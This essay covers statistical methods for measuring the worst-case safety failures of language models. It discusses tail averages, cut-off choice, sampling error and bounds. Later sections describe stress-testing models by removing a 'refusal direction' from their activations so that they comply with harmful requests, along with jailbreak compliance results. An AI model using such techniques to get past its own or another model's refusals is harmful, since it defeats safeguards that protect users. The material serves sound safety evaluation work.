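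Suppose we add responses to a pool, and they all score too well to enter the tail. If the original responses make up a share h of the enlarged pool, the new tail average at α equals the old one at α/h. For example, if the lowest scores all come from adversarial prompts, the worst 1% of the pool is the worst 20% of the adversarial responses when those make up 5% of the pool, but the worst 2% when they make up half. Two evaluators who report "the worst 1%" for the same model could therefore be describing very different sets of responses.

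The right mix of prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Zhao and colleagues combine adversarial prompts from the ALERT dataset with ordinary ones from the OpenRLHF collection, leaving out the longest. They suggest adversarial prompts for studying robustness, ordinary prompts for studying rare failures in normal use, and a mixture for both. A random sample of a product's real traffic, if one is available, would be better for predicting how that product will behave.

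Whatever mix of prompts they choose, evaluators should settle on it before testing, use it for every model they compare, and publish it. Zhao and colleagues published their full datasets. If the prompts are too sensitive to release, readers would still learn a good deal from the share of prompts in each category.

The alternative is to report a separate tail average for each category, such as ordinary questions, medical advice, and jailbreaks. Adding easy questions to one category then does not change the averages for the others. Horwitz and colleagues likewise check their results across separate groups of held-out prompts.

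Splitting the pool by category leaves fewer responses in each tail. The worst 1% of 10,000 responses is 100 responses, but if they are split into 20 equal categories, the worst 1% of each is only five. Readers also can't calculate the pooled figure from the category figures, because the worst 1% of the pool may include a tenth of one category and nothing from another. If evaluators published each response's score with its prompt and category, readers could calculate both the pooled and category figures at any cut-off and for any mix of categories.

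## Choosing the percentile and seeing how the result depends on it

After fixing the pool, an evaluator still has to choose the cut-off, α. In an example below that compares two models, lowering α from 10% to 0.2% changes one model's tail average from 1.8 to −8 and reverses which of the two is safer.

### From the worst response to the mean

At α = 100%, the tail average is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, the tail average approaches the lowest score, and in a pool of n responses it equals that score once α is 1/n or less. The ten scores used earlier (−5, −3, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4) have tail averages of −5 at 10%, −4 at 20%, −1.6 at 50% and 0.4 at 100%.

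In between, the tail average rises smoothly. Multiplying the definition by α gives

α × T(α) = ∫₀ᵅ q(u) du

and differentiating both sides gives the slope:

dT/dα = (q(α) − T(α)) / α

Widening the tail slightly adds responses that score q(α), the score at the tail's edge, which pulls the average towards q(α). No response in the tail scores above q(α), so the average never falls as the tail widens. *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022) relies on the same two properties, that expected shortfall changes without jumps and in only one direction as its level changes.

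With the ten scores at α = 25%, the quantile is −1 and the tail average is −3.4, so the slope is 2.4/0.25 = 9.6, or about 0.1 for each extra percentage point. At α = 100%, the slope is 3.6. Dividing by α tends to make the curve steep at the small cut-offs that safety evaluators use, and an ordinary axis squeezes that part of the curve into a narrow strip at the left. A logarithmic axis is better because it gives equal space to each tenfold change in α. On that axis the slope is q(α) − T(α), the gap between the score at the tail's edge and the average inside it.

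When scores follow a bell curve, the worst 10% average 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, the worst 1% average 2.67 below, and the worst 0.1% average 3.37 below. A hundredfold change in the cut-off moves the result by only 1.6 standard deviations. A much larger drop over the same range suggests a separate group of bad responses that ordinary scatter cannot explain.

Two tail averages from the same pool also determine the average of the responses between them. For cut-offs α₁ and α₂, with α₂ the larger:

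average between α₁ and α₂ = (α₂T(α₂) − α₁T(α₁)) / (α₂ − α₁)

In the example with ten scores, the formula gives (0.5 × −1.6 − 0.2 × −4) / 0.3 = 0 for the band between 20% and 50%, which matches the average of the three scores in that band, −1, 0 and 1. The formula is useful for checking published figures, because a band's average can't be lower than the average for a worse band or higher than the scorer's maximum.

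### Frequent mild failures and rare severe ones

The earlier formula for safe and unsafe labels extends to any model with only two possible scores. If a fraction p of responses are failures that score b and the rest score g, the tail average is b when α is at most p. When α is larger, ordinary responses fill the rest of the tail:

T(α) = (p × b + (α − p) × g) / α = g − (p/α)(g − b)

A cut-off narrower than the failure rate therefore measures only severity. With a wider cut-off, the tail also includes ordinary responses, so failures make up only a tenth of it when the cut-off is ten times the failure rate. The tail average then depends on p(g − b), the failure rate times the depth of each failure, as does the mean. So if two models have equal ordinary scores and α is larger than both failure rates, the tail average ranks them in the same order as the mean.

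Suppose two hypothetical models both score 2 on their ordinary responses. Model X fails 2% of the time and scores −3 when it does, while Model Y fails 0.2% of the time and scores −8 when it does.

| Responses averaged | Model X | Model Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the mean) | 1.90 | 1.98 | Y |
| Worst 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | Y |
| Worst 2% | −3 | 1.0 | Y |
| Worst 1% | −3 | 0 | Y |
| Worst 0.5% | −3 | −2 | Y |
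| Worst 0.2% | −3 | −8 | X |

The ranking reverses at α = 0.4%. At that cut-off, half of Y's tail is failures and half is ordinary responses, so it averages −3, the same as X's. In general, the ranking reverses at Y's failure rate multiplied by the ratio of Y's failure depth to X's, here 0.2% × 10/5. This happens only if the model with the rarer, deeper failures has the better mean. If its mean is worse, it scores worse at every cut-off.

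As with models C and D, both rankings are valid. Someone might prefer Y for writing marketing copy but X for talking to suicidal teenagers. The choice depends on how much worse a −8 is than a −3, and on whether the scorer measures that difference properly.

The cut-off also determines which improvements an evaluator can detect. Suppose Y's developer halves its failure rate, or alternatively leaves the rate alone and halves the depth of each failure, so that failures score −3 instead of −8:

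| Version of Y | Mean | Worst 1% | Worst 0.2% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Half as many failures | 1.99 | 1.0 | −3 | −8 |
| Failures half as deep | 1.99 | 1.0 | −3 | −3 |

Halving the failure rate changes the mean by 0.01 and the worst-1% average by 1.0, but leaves the worst-0.1% average unchanged. Halving the depth has the same effect on the first three columns. Only the worst-0.1% average differs between the two improvements, because only its tail is narrow enough to contain nothing but failures in every version.

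By the same arithmetic, looking only at the worst 1% can unfairly hide improvement in a model that fails often. If X's developer halves its failure rate from 2% to 1%, X produces ten fewer failures in every 1,000 responses, compared with one fewer for Y. Yet X's worst-1% average stays at −3, while Y's improves by a full point.

Real failures don't all get the same score, which weakens this result. If X's failures were spread evenly between −5 and −1, the worst 1% of responses would be the worse half of those failures and would average −4. Halving the number of failures at every score would raise that average to −3. The tail average would reflect the improvement, but it would look as though the failures had become less severe.

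Ordinary responses vary too, and this is a bigger problem for wide cut-offs. If their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst 10% average 0.25 without any failures. Adding Y's failures lowers that to 0.07, but a failure-free model with 10% more scatter would also get 0.07. At this cut-off, the average doesn't distinguish a model that occasionally says something appalling from one whose harmless answers vary slightly more in quality. At 1%, Y's failures lower the average from −0.67 to −2.19, and at 0.1% they lower it from −1.37 to −8. For failures as rare as Y's, the worst 10% is probably too wide to be very useful.

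### Training at one cut-off and testing at another

Liu and colleagues provide the fullest published table of how tail averages for trained language models change with α. Their main aim was to build a model with an adjustable level of caution. Risk-averse training normally fixes α in advance, so a developer who wants a different α has to train again. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model that takes α as an extra input, so an operator can choose α each time the model runs.

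Each training step takes eight prompts and pairs each with a value of α drawn from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The model writes 32 responses per prompt. A second, small network predicts the threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for that prompt and α, and responses that score below t incur a penalty proportional to their shortfall divided by α. The original model's parameters stay frozen. Training adds five small sets of adjustments to them, and another small network converts α into a blend of the five. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, an open research model with only 70 million parameters, and the additions increased its size by about 1%.

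For comparison, they used the method of Chaudhary and colleagues to train separate policies (the reinforcement-learning term for trained models) at each of the five values of α. They scored every policy at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with per-prompt tail averages and five random seeds. The table gives results for two of their three tasks. Safe-RLHF has prompts covering 19 categories of harm, and a model trained to rate harmfulness scores the responses. On IMDB, the policy completes a film review, and the score is a classifier's probability that the text is positive.

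| Policy trained at | Safe-RLHF, worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% | IMDB, worst 20% | IMDB, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| α = 30% | 7.01 | 8.72 | 8.90 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| α = 50% | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| α = 70% | 5.47 | 6.85 | 8.78 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| α = 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

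On Safe-RLHF, the policies trained at 10% and 70% score 9.14 and 9.16 on the worst 80% of responses, so an evaluator who looked only at that cut-off would conclude that they were equally safe. On the worst 20%, they score 8.48 and 5.47. That difference is large, since the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2, while the difference at 80% is negligible. The policy trained on the narrowest tail also seems to do about as well as the others at wider cut-offs, since no other policy beats it by more than 0.04 at any cut-off. The third task, toxicity, shows a similar pattern. Scores range only from −0.094 to −0.082 at 80%, but from −0.292 to −0.105 at 20%.

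IMDB looks like a real case of reversal. The order of the five policies at 20% is exactly the opposite of their order at 80%, as one would expect if training on a narrow tail protected the worst reviews at the expense of typical ones. But the standard deviations between seeds are between 0.21 and 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the whole range at 80% is only 0.10. With five seeds, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The 0.37 difference at 20% is more convincing, though still not secure. (IMDB also measures cheerfulness, not safety.)

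Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with each other. For each prompt, the worst 20% is the lowest 13 of 64 responses, and the worst 80% is the lowest 52. On IMDB, the policy trained at 90% averages 0.29 over the lowest 13. Even if the next 39 all got the maximum score of 1, the lowest 52 would average only 0.82, but the table has 0.89, so the two numbers can't describe the same responses. The Safe-RLHF row for the policy trained at 70% has a similar inconsistency. By the formula for bands, its responses between 40% and 60% would average 12.6, while those between 60% and 80%, which rank higher, would average only 10.3. Fresh samples or separate runs for each cut-off might account for part of this, but differences between columns are less reliable than the standard deviations suggest.

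Liu and colleagues also report results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are 40 and more than 100 times larger than Pythia-70M. On Safe-RLHF, all 20 averages for the separately trained Pythia-2.8B policies are exactly 0.05 above the corresponding averages for Pythia-70M. For Llama, all 20 are 0.11 or 0.12 above. Training runs on three different models would be very unlikely to produce the same table shifted by a constant, so the larger models should not count as independent confirmation.

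The adjustable model did about as well as the best separate policy at each cut-off, scoring 8.54 on the worst 20% of Safe-RLHF and 9.19 on the worst 80%. Its setting also had the intended effect. With the evaluation fixed at the worst 20%, raising the setting from 16% to 46% lowered the score from 8.55 to 6.12. In one example, a user asked the 2.8-billion-parameter version for a poison to kill their boss. At a setting of 20%, it refused and suggested legal advice or a new job, which scored 4.53. At 80%, it also began by refusing, but then recommended that anyone making a lethal poison work under a licensed professional, and the response scored −2.29.

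The table therefore supports the two-score model's prediction that policies can look the same at a wide cut-off but differ at a narrower one. The table provides no evidence about the cut-offs that matter most for rare failures, because its narrowest tail is still a fifth of all responses.

### Ways to choose the cut-off

Liu and colleagues leave the choice of α to whoever deploys the model. They state that no field that uses the measure appears to have a universally accepted way to choose it. People usually follow a regulation or try several values, and studies of energy systems often use values between 10% and 1%. Behavioural researchers have instead inferred α from people's choices, by finding the value that best explains the risks those people accepted. That might one day help to set α for chatbots, but it would describe how much risk people tolerate, not how much they should.

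Published language-model evaluations use widely different percentiles. Zhao's group used 0.01%, Abhishek's used 5%, and Zhang's used 20%. The differences partly reflect what each group was measuring and how many responses it could collect.

#### Matching a threshold checked by reading

Zhao and colleagues first set failure thresholds by reading responses, choosing −5 for their smaller model and −7 for the larger one, whose rewards usually ran from about −10 to 10. They then chose cut-offs of 0.01% and 0.3% so that the responses in each tail would have scores similar to those below the threshold. They deliberately made the thresholds strict because nonsense and irrelevant text often scored low too, though usually not that low. This kept most of that text out but also missed some bad responses.

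For most evaluators, the best starting point is probably to choose α by reading a baseline model's low-scoring responses, because the choice is then based on what the tail contains. An evaluator can sort the model's responses by score, read samples from successive score bands, and find the score below which most responses are real failures. The share of all responses that fall below that score is then a natural value for α.

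An evaluator can choose α so that the threshold equals either the score at the tail's edge or the average inside the tail. The second option gives a larger α. Finance researchers call the ratio of the larger α to the smaller one PELVE, the probability equivalent level of value at risk and expected shortfall. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (2022) gives an example in which the quantile at 1% equals the tail average at 2.5%, a ratio of 2.5. For a bell curve at 1%, the ratio is about 2.6. If the share of responses below a score falls exponentially as the score falls, the ratio is e, or about 2.7. So if 0.4% of responses score below −5 in such a tail, the worst 0.4% average somewhat below −5, and the worst 1.1% average −5.

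With a cut-off equal to the baseline's failure rate, the tail average is very sensitive to improvement but may not change when the model gets worse. For Y at α = 0.2%, halving the failure rate raises the tail average from −8 to −3, but doubling it leaves the average at −8 because the tail already contained only failures. At α = 1%, doubling Y's failure rate lowers the tail average from 0 to −2. An evaluator worried that a model might get worse should therefore choose a cut-off several times the current failure rate, or report the failure rate as well.

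The match also holds only for the model that the evaluator used to set it. The worst 0.3% of responses may all be failures in one model but mostly harmless in a safer one. The evaluator should still use the same α for every model, because tail averages at different cut-offs aren't comparable, and should say which model set the cut-off.

#### Matching the volume of use

Zhao and colleagues' point about billions of queries suggests a different rule. If a product gives N responses in some period and the operator is concerned about the worst m of them, α should be m/N. An operator concerned about the worst 100 of a million daily responses needs α = 0.01%. A clinic whose chatbot answers 200 questions a day could use α = 0.5% to look at the worst answer of the day.

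If the concern is the worst of k responses, the earlier formula relating tail averages to the expected worst response gives α = 2/(k + 1), or about 0.02% for 10,000 responses.

This rule is attractive because it ties the number to something that will happen, but it can require a very large sample. A tail of 100 responses at one in a million requires a pool of 100 million. With a much smaller pool, the tail average rests on a few responses and has a large sampling error. A wider cut-off is a poor substitute when failures are that rare, because a one-in-a-million response that scores ten points below the rest lowers the worst-1% average by only 0.001. Evaluators who can't collect enough responses may do better to forecast the risk, as Jones and colleagues do, than to report a tail average at whatever cut-off their sample allows.

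Volume also differs between customers of the same model. A developer that sells access to thousands of companies has no single N, and a cut-off suited to its total traffic would be far narrower than most of its customers need.

#### Following a convention

The convention in banking is a 97.5% level, which is α = 2.5% in the notation used here. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree capital rules, proposed in 2012 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, and settled on this level in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013). One reason the Committee gave there for the change was that value at risk fails to capture tail risk. The requirement is now in the Committee's *Internal models approach*, whose current version has applied since January 2023.

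The 2.5% level makes sense as a replacement for the earlier rule, which used value at risk at 1%. For losses that follow a bell curve, value at risk at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.5% is 2.34, so the change would leave a bank's capital requirement almost the same. *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* (2025) shows that such a switch lowers the requirement if the new level divided by the old one, here 2.5, is larger than the portfolio's PELVE. Portfolios with heavy tails, where extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve, tend to have a higher PELVE, so their requirement goes up.

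None of this makes 2.5% a sensible default for language models, whose evaluators have no earlier 1% rule to match. A bank's figure describes losses over ten days, so the worst 2.5% is one ten-day period in 40, whereas for a chatbot that gives a million responses a day, it is 25,000 responses a day. If the chatbot is reasonably safe, nearly all of those will be harmless, and the average will mostly measure differences among harmless responses.

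The more useful lesson from banking is that the convention covers much more than α. The Basel Committee also requires banks to calibrate the figure to the worst 12-month period for their current portfolio, using a record that goes back at least to 2007. A 2.5% tail from a crisis year is a far harsher test than the same tail from a calm one. The equivalent for language models would be to agree on α together with a prompt set and its share of adversarial prompts, because what a cut-off measures depends on the prompts. Until then, choosing 2.5% because banks do would make results look rigorous without making them comparable.

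### Fixing α in advance and showing the whole curve

Whichever rule evaluators use, they should choose α before they see the results. Otherwise, when comparing models X and Y, Y's developer could report the worst 1%, where Y leads by three points, and X's developer could report the worst 0.2%, where X leads by five. Both figures would be accurate, and each developer could give a plausible reason for the cut-off. Recording α in the evaluation plan, along with the prompts and sampling settings, prevents developers from choosing the cut-off that favors their model. Evaluators can still read baseline responses to set a threshold if they do so before comparing the models.

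A single cut-off chosen in advance can still be uninformative, so the evaluator should also plot the tail average at every α. *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* calls this plot the ES curve. To compute it without collecting new responses, the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes a running average. The average of the first j scores is the tail average at α = j/n. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic and run from 1/n to 100%, with the number of responses in the tail marked along it so that readers can see where the curve is based on only a few.

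Model Y's curve would be flat at −8 up to 0.2%, then rise steeply and level off towards 1.98. The position of the bend shows how common the failures are, and the height of the flat part shows how bad they are. With real scores, the flat part will slope and the bend will be rounded. A curve that rises gently all the way suggests a spread of better and worse responses, with no separate group of failures.

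When comparing two models, the evaluator should first check whether their curves cross. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the choice of α affects the size of the difference but not the ranking. Nitsure and colleagues use this comparison. If the curves cross, the evaluator should report the value of α where they cross, with a range of uncertainty. For X and Y, the evaluator would report that Y is safer on average and at every cut-off above 0.4%, and that X is safer for anyone concerned with the worst 1 in 250 responses or a smaller fraction. A buyer can act on that statement without accepting the evaluator's choice of α.

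## Estimating the tail average from a limited sample

A tail average depends on only a small fraction of the responses that an evaluator collects. In the two experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the tail contained five of 50,000 responses and 30 of 10,000. If they had tested the same models again with new prompts and samples, different responses would have filled the tail and the averages would have changed. The size of the change depends mostly on the tail count, αn.

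### The standard error

For n independent responses, the standard error of the tail average is approximately

√[ (s² + (1 − α)d²) / (αn) ]

where s is the standard deviation of the scores inside the tail, and d is the gap between the quantile at α and the tail average.

The formula follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, t − (1/α) × [mean shortfall below t], with t at the quantile. The expression peaks there and is nearly flat, so a small error in t hardly matters. This means t can be treated as fixed, and only the mean shortfall varies from sample to sample. A fraction α of responses fall below t by an amount with mean d and variance s², and the rest have zero shortfall. The variance of the shortfall over the whole pool is α(s² + d²) − α²d². Dividing this by α² and by n gives the square of the standard error.

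With 10,000 responses, α = 1%, and s and d both equal to 1.5, the standard error of the tail average is √((2.25 + 0.99 × 2.25)/100), or 0.21. If the 10,000 scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their mean is 0.02, about a tenth as large.

The number of very bad responses varies from one sample of 10,000 to another, and the term with d accounts for this variation. Dividing the standard deviation of the 100 tail scores by √100 leaves it out by treating the tail as a fixed group of responses, so the result, 0.15, is too small.

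Estimating the tail average precisely takes many more responses when the cut-off is small. With the same s and d, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 450 responses in the tail. That means sampling 45,000 responses in total at α = 1% and 4.5 million at α = 0.01%.

The tail count can also make an estimate look more reliable than it is when failures fill only part of the tail. Model Y from the earlier comparison fails 0.2% of the time, scoring −8, and otherwise scores 2. The worst 1% of 1,000 responses is ten responses, and on average only two of them are failures. The true tail average is 0. Here s is 4 and d is 2, so the standard error is 1.4. An evaluator should therefore report the number of failures in the tail as well as the tail count.

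### A bias towards safety

The plain estimate also tends to be too high, which makes a model look safer than it is. Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression shows why. For any threshold fixed in advance, the expression is correct on average. But sorting the scores and averaging the lowest amounts to using the threshold that gives the highest value for that sample, which can only raise the result.

When the share of responses below a score falls exponentially as the score falls, s equals d and the bias is about d divided by twice the tail count. With d = 1.5:

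| Tail count | Standard error | Average bias towards safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The bias is small compared with the standard error in a smooth tail like this one, but it can be much larger when failures form a separate group. At α = 0.2%, model Y's true tail average is −8. A sample of 1,000 responses has no failures 14% of the time, which gives an estimate of 2. It has exactly one failure 27% of the time, which gives −3, and two or more 59% of the time, which gives −8. The average estimate is −5.3. The estimate can be too high but never too low, because the true tail already consists entirely of failures.

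Because the bias shrinks as the pool grows, a model tested on 1,000 responses has an unfair advantage over one tested on 50,000.

### Confidence intervals

The standard-error formula assumes independent responses, but responses to the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose 10,000 responses come from 2,500 prompts with four responses each, and the worst 100 all come from 25 prompts that fail every time. A fresh set of 2,500 prompts would contain 25 such prompts, give or take five, and so produce 100 failures, give or take 20. Independent failures would vary by only ten, so the true standard error here is twice what the formula gives.

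To calculate the standard error, the evaluator takes each response's shortfall below the quantile (zero for most responses), divides it by α, and averages the results within each prompt. The standard error is the standard deviation of these prompt averages divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

The bootstrap is a common alternative, and it has to respect the same grouping:

1. Draw prompts at random from the evaluation, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
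2. Take all the responses to each prompt drawn, and count them twice if the prompt came up twice.
3. Recalculate the tail average.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

Resampling single responses instead of whole prompts would treat four failures on one bad prompt as four separate pieces of evidence, making the interval too narrow. But if an evaluator cares only about the prompts on the list, such as a fixed set of questions a product must handle, it is right to keep every prompt and resample the responses within each.

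Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the tail count is very small, because a resample can only contain responses from the original sample. When the tail count is one, no resample can score below the lowest observed response. With an exponential tail, the true tail average lies below that response about 69% of the time, so the "95%" interval misses it at least that often. In the 14% of evaluations where model Y does not fail, every resample gives exactly 2, so the interval has zero width.

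Zhao and colleagues reasonably used bootstrap intervals, with 5,000 resamples, because failure rates close to zero don't follow a bell curve. Each plotted point is more reliable than a tail count of five suggests, because it averages ten training runs for the smaller model (about 50 tail responses in total) or five for the larger (about 150). But if they resampled the training runs, as the captions suggest, the intervals for the larger model come from only five numbers. Even with well-behaved data, a nominal 95% interval computed this way contains the true value only about 85% of the time, and drawing more resamples doesn't raise that rate. If every run answered the same held-out prompts, the intervals also leave out the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

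When the tail contains fewer than about 30 responses, reporting their individual scores is probably more honest than putting a confidence interval around their average. The evaluator can also report an upper bound on the failure rate. If n independent responses contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 1,000 responses without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%.

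### Guaranteed bounds

A guaranteed bound holds with at least a stated probability at any sample size, unlike a bootstrap interval. Zollo and colleagues used such bounds in 2024 to choose a chatbot's instructions. In their example, an organisation combines five instructions with five sample exchanges to make 25 candidates, and wants 95% confidence that the 80th percentile of toxicity is no higher than 0.125. The method keeps the candidates that meet this requirement, and the guarantee covers all of them at once.

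To estimate a tail average, the method first finds a pessimistic limit for every quantile simultaneously, then averages those limits over the worst α. The oldest way to get the limits, due to Kolmogorov and Smirnov, adds a fixed margin to the observed share of responses below each score. At 95% confidence the margin is √(ln 20 / 2n), or 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 responses. Because this is wider than the worst 1%, it guarantees only that the worst-1% average is no lower than the scorer's minimum, which is true without any data.

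At α = 10%, the same margin is tolerable. Suppose the lowest possible score is −10 and the lowest 8.8% of observed scores average −2. The method assigns a score of −10 to the remaining 1.2 percentage points and guarantees a tail average of at least −3. Zollo and colleagues also use a method by Berk and Jones, which has a much narrower margin at the extremes.

An evaluator who needs only one cut-off can get a useful bound on the tail average with a simpler method. The evaluator fixes a failure threshold in advance, counts the failures, and computes an exact binomial interval for the failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 independent responses give an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. If failures are scores below −5 and the minimum score is −10, then in the worst case 0.18% of responses score −10 and the rest of the worst 1% score −5. The tail average is therefore at least (0.18 × −10) + (0.82 ×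 −5), or −5.9.

All these bounds need a lowest possible score, since a single unseen response with an unlimited penalty could make the average arbitrarily low. They also require test conversations drawn at random from those the deployed model will have. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to a changed mix of inputs, provided the evaluator has unscored examples of the new mix. Otherwise, a bound computed from adversarial prompts is not guaranteed to hold for ordinary traffic, or vice versa. Researchers are still working on such guarantees, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

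### Sampling failures from a less safe model

None of these methods finds failures that the sample missed. Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, does so by sampling from a different distribution, in which the failures are common, and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe copy of the model under test:

1. *Steer the model.* They feed it 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and compare its average internal activations on the two sets. The difference gives a "refusal direction". Partly removing this direction from the activations, at every layer and token, makes the model much more willing to comply.
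2. *Blend the two models.* At each token, they mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's.
3. *Switch back.* The steered model writes only the first part of the response, and the original model finishes it.
4. *Reweight.* Each response gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the number of all responses.

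Suppose the original model complies with a request once in 10,000 tries and the modified model complies half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful response has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Of 500 responses from the modified model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Sampling 500 responses directly from the original model would produce no harmful response about 95% of the time.

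In this ideal case, importance sampling would need 10,000 times fewer responses than plain sampling for the same precision. The actual reduction is much smaller because the weights are very unequal. The weight of a 200-token response is the product of 200 ratios, so a few responses can dominate the total. The blending and switching in steps 2 and 3 limit this. If the original model makes up a tenth of the blend, no single token can raise the weight more than tenfold, and tokens after the switch don't change it.

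Angell and colleagues choose the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point automatically. They sample from many settings and look for the one that gives the most probability to harmful responses that the original model might plausibly write. They run this search on a tenth of the requests, then use one setting for every request.

On the 313 harmful StrongREJECT benchmark requests mentioned earlier, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples per request, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Importance sampling also did at least as well as plain sampling on sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 questions for each, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

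The rise under repeated sampling described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B appeared in all five models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise may come from errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even for a model that never complied. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge makes this mistake less often than that, at least on their responses.

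A separate check supports the estimates. The researchers had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each request and used importance sampling to pick the most dangerous one. Then, for 100 of the requests, they drew 100 plain samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the chosen paraphrases, and the other two models showed similar increases.

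The smallest estimates deserve less trust. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. This shows only that Phi-4 was very unlikely to write the harmful answers its steered copy wrote. It might write others, with a different wording or approach, that the steered copy seldom produces. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) object more generally that the modified distribution must cover every region where failures occur, and that building it usually requires knowing where those regions are. They add that the method has to produce many failures during testing, which is a problem if failures do real damage.

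Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply the method to a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single-turn conversations with models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They give formulas for extending it to longer conversations and reasoning models but haven't tried them.

Angell and colleagues estimate failure rates, but the same weights can give a tail average. The evaluator sorts the responses from lowest to highest score, takes them in order until their weights add up to α times the number of samples, and calculates their weighted average. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.1%, the weights must add up to 1. If each bad response has a weight of 0.002, the tail average uses 500 responses instead of the one that plain sampling would provide.

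### Newer estimators

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe copy of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that lacks the refusal direction. The model complies less often as the blend moves towards the original, and once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line. They fit a line to the blends where compliance is common enough to measure and extend it to the original model.

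Pernice and Aranguri tested this on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, trying to distinguish those it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling. But the importance sampling they tested drew directly from the copy without refusals and didn't use the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The test also measured how well each method ranks requests, not how close its estimates are. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they observed the straight line in one model, and if the relationship isn't linear in another model, the method can't correct the error.

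Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a third method, which needs no unsafe copy, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and redistribute effort while it writes. They start many responses at once, each with an equal weight. Every few tokens, they group the partial responses, at first by the model's internal activations and later by their safety scores. They then copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, so that each group has about the same number, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members. Because this keeps each group's total weight the same, the final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

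How much this helps is less clear. In the main experiment, a tiny story-writing model had about a one-in-80,000 chance of continuing a given opening with a toxic story. With 14,336 samples per run, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by score alone was less than half as efficient. Liu, Didier and colleagues also report the spread for the method of Angell and colleagues. By the same calculation, that method is about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling on this task, far from a tenfold saving.

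They also report that the best groupings came within about 4% of the true probability on average, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because individual runs varied so much that an average over 40 runs still has a standard error of at least a quarter of the true value. The "true" value is also uncertain, since it was estimated from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

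The method was more convincing on one of the jailbreak tasks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with a request about illegal goods in 0.25% of 10,000 plain samples. With about a tenth as many samples, the new method estimated 0.31% and importance sampling 0.57%. The other two requests in the main comparison had failure rates above 2%, which plain sampling could have measured well enough.

The most useful result for tail averages comes from a test in which Liu, Didier and colleagues set each method up to find very toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate how often the model wrote moderately toxic ones. At the lowest toxicity threshold, importance sampling underestimated the rate by 58% because it had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The new method was within 2% with most groupings. A tail average needs accurate weights for every response in the tail, and the evaluator doesn't know where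 the tail ends until the estimate is complete. An unsafe copy tuned to one narrow kind of failure could therefore give a misleading tail average even if its estimate of the failure rate is right.

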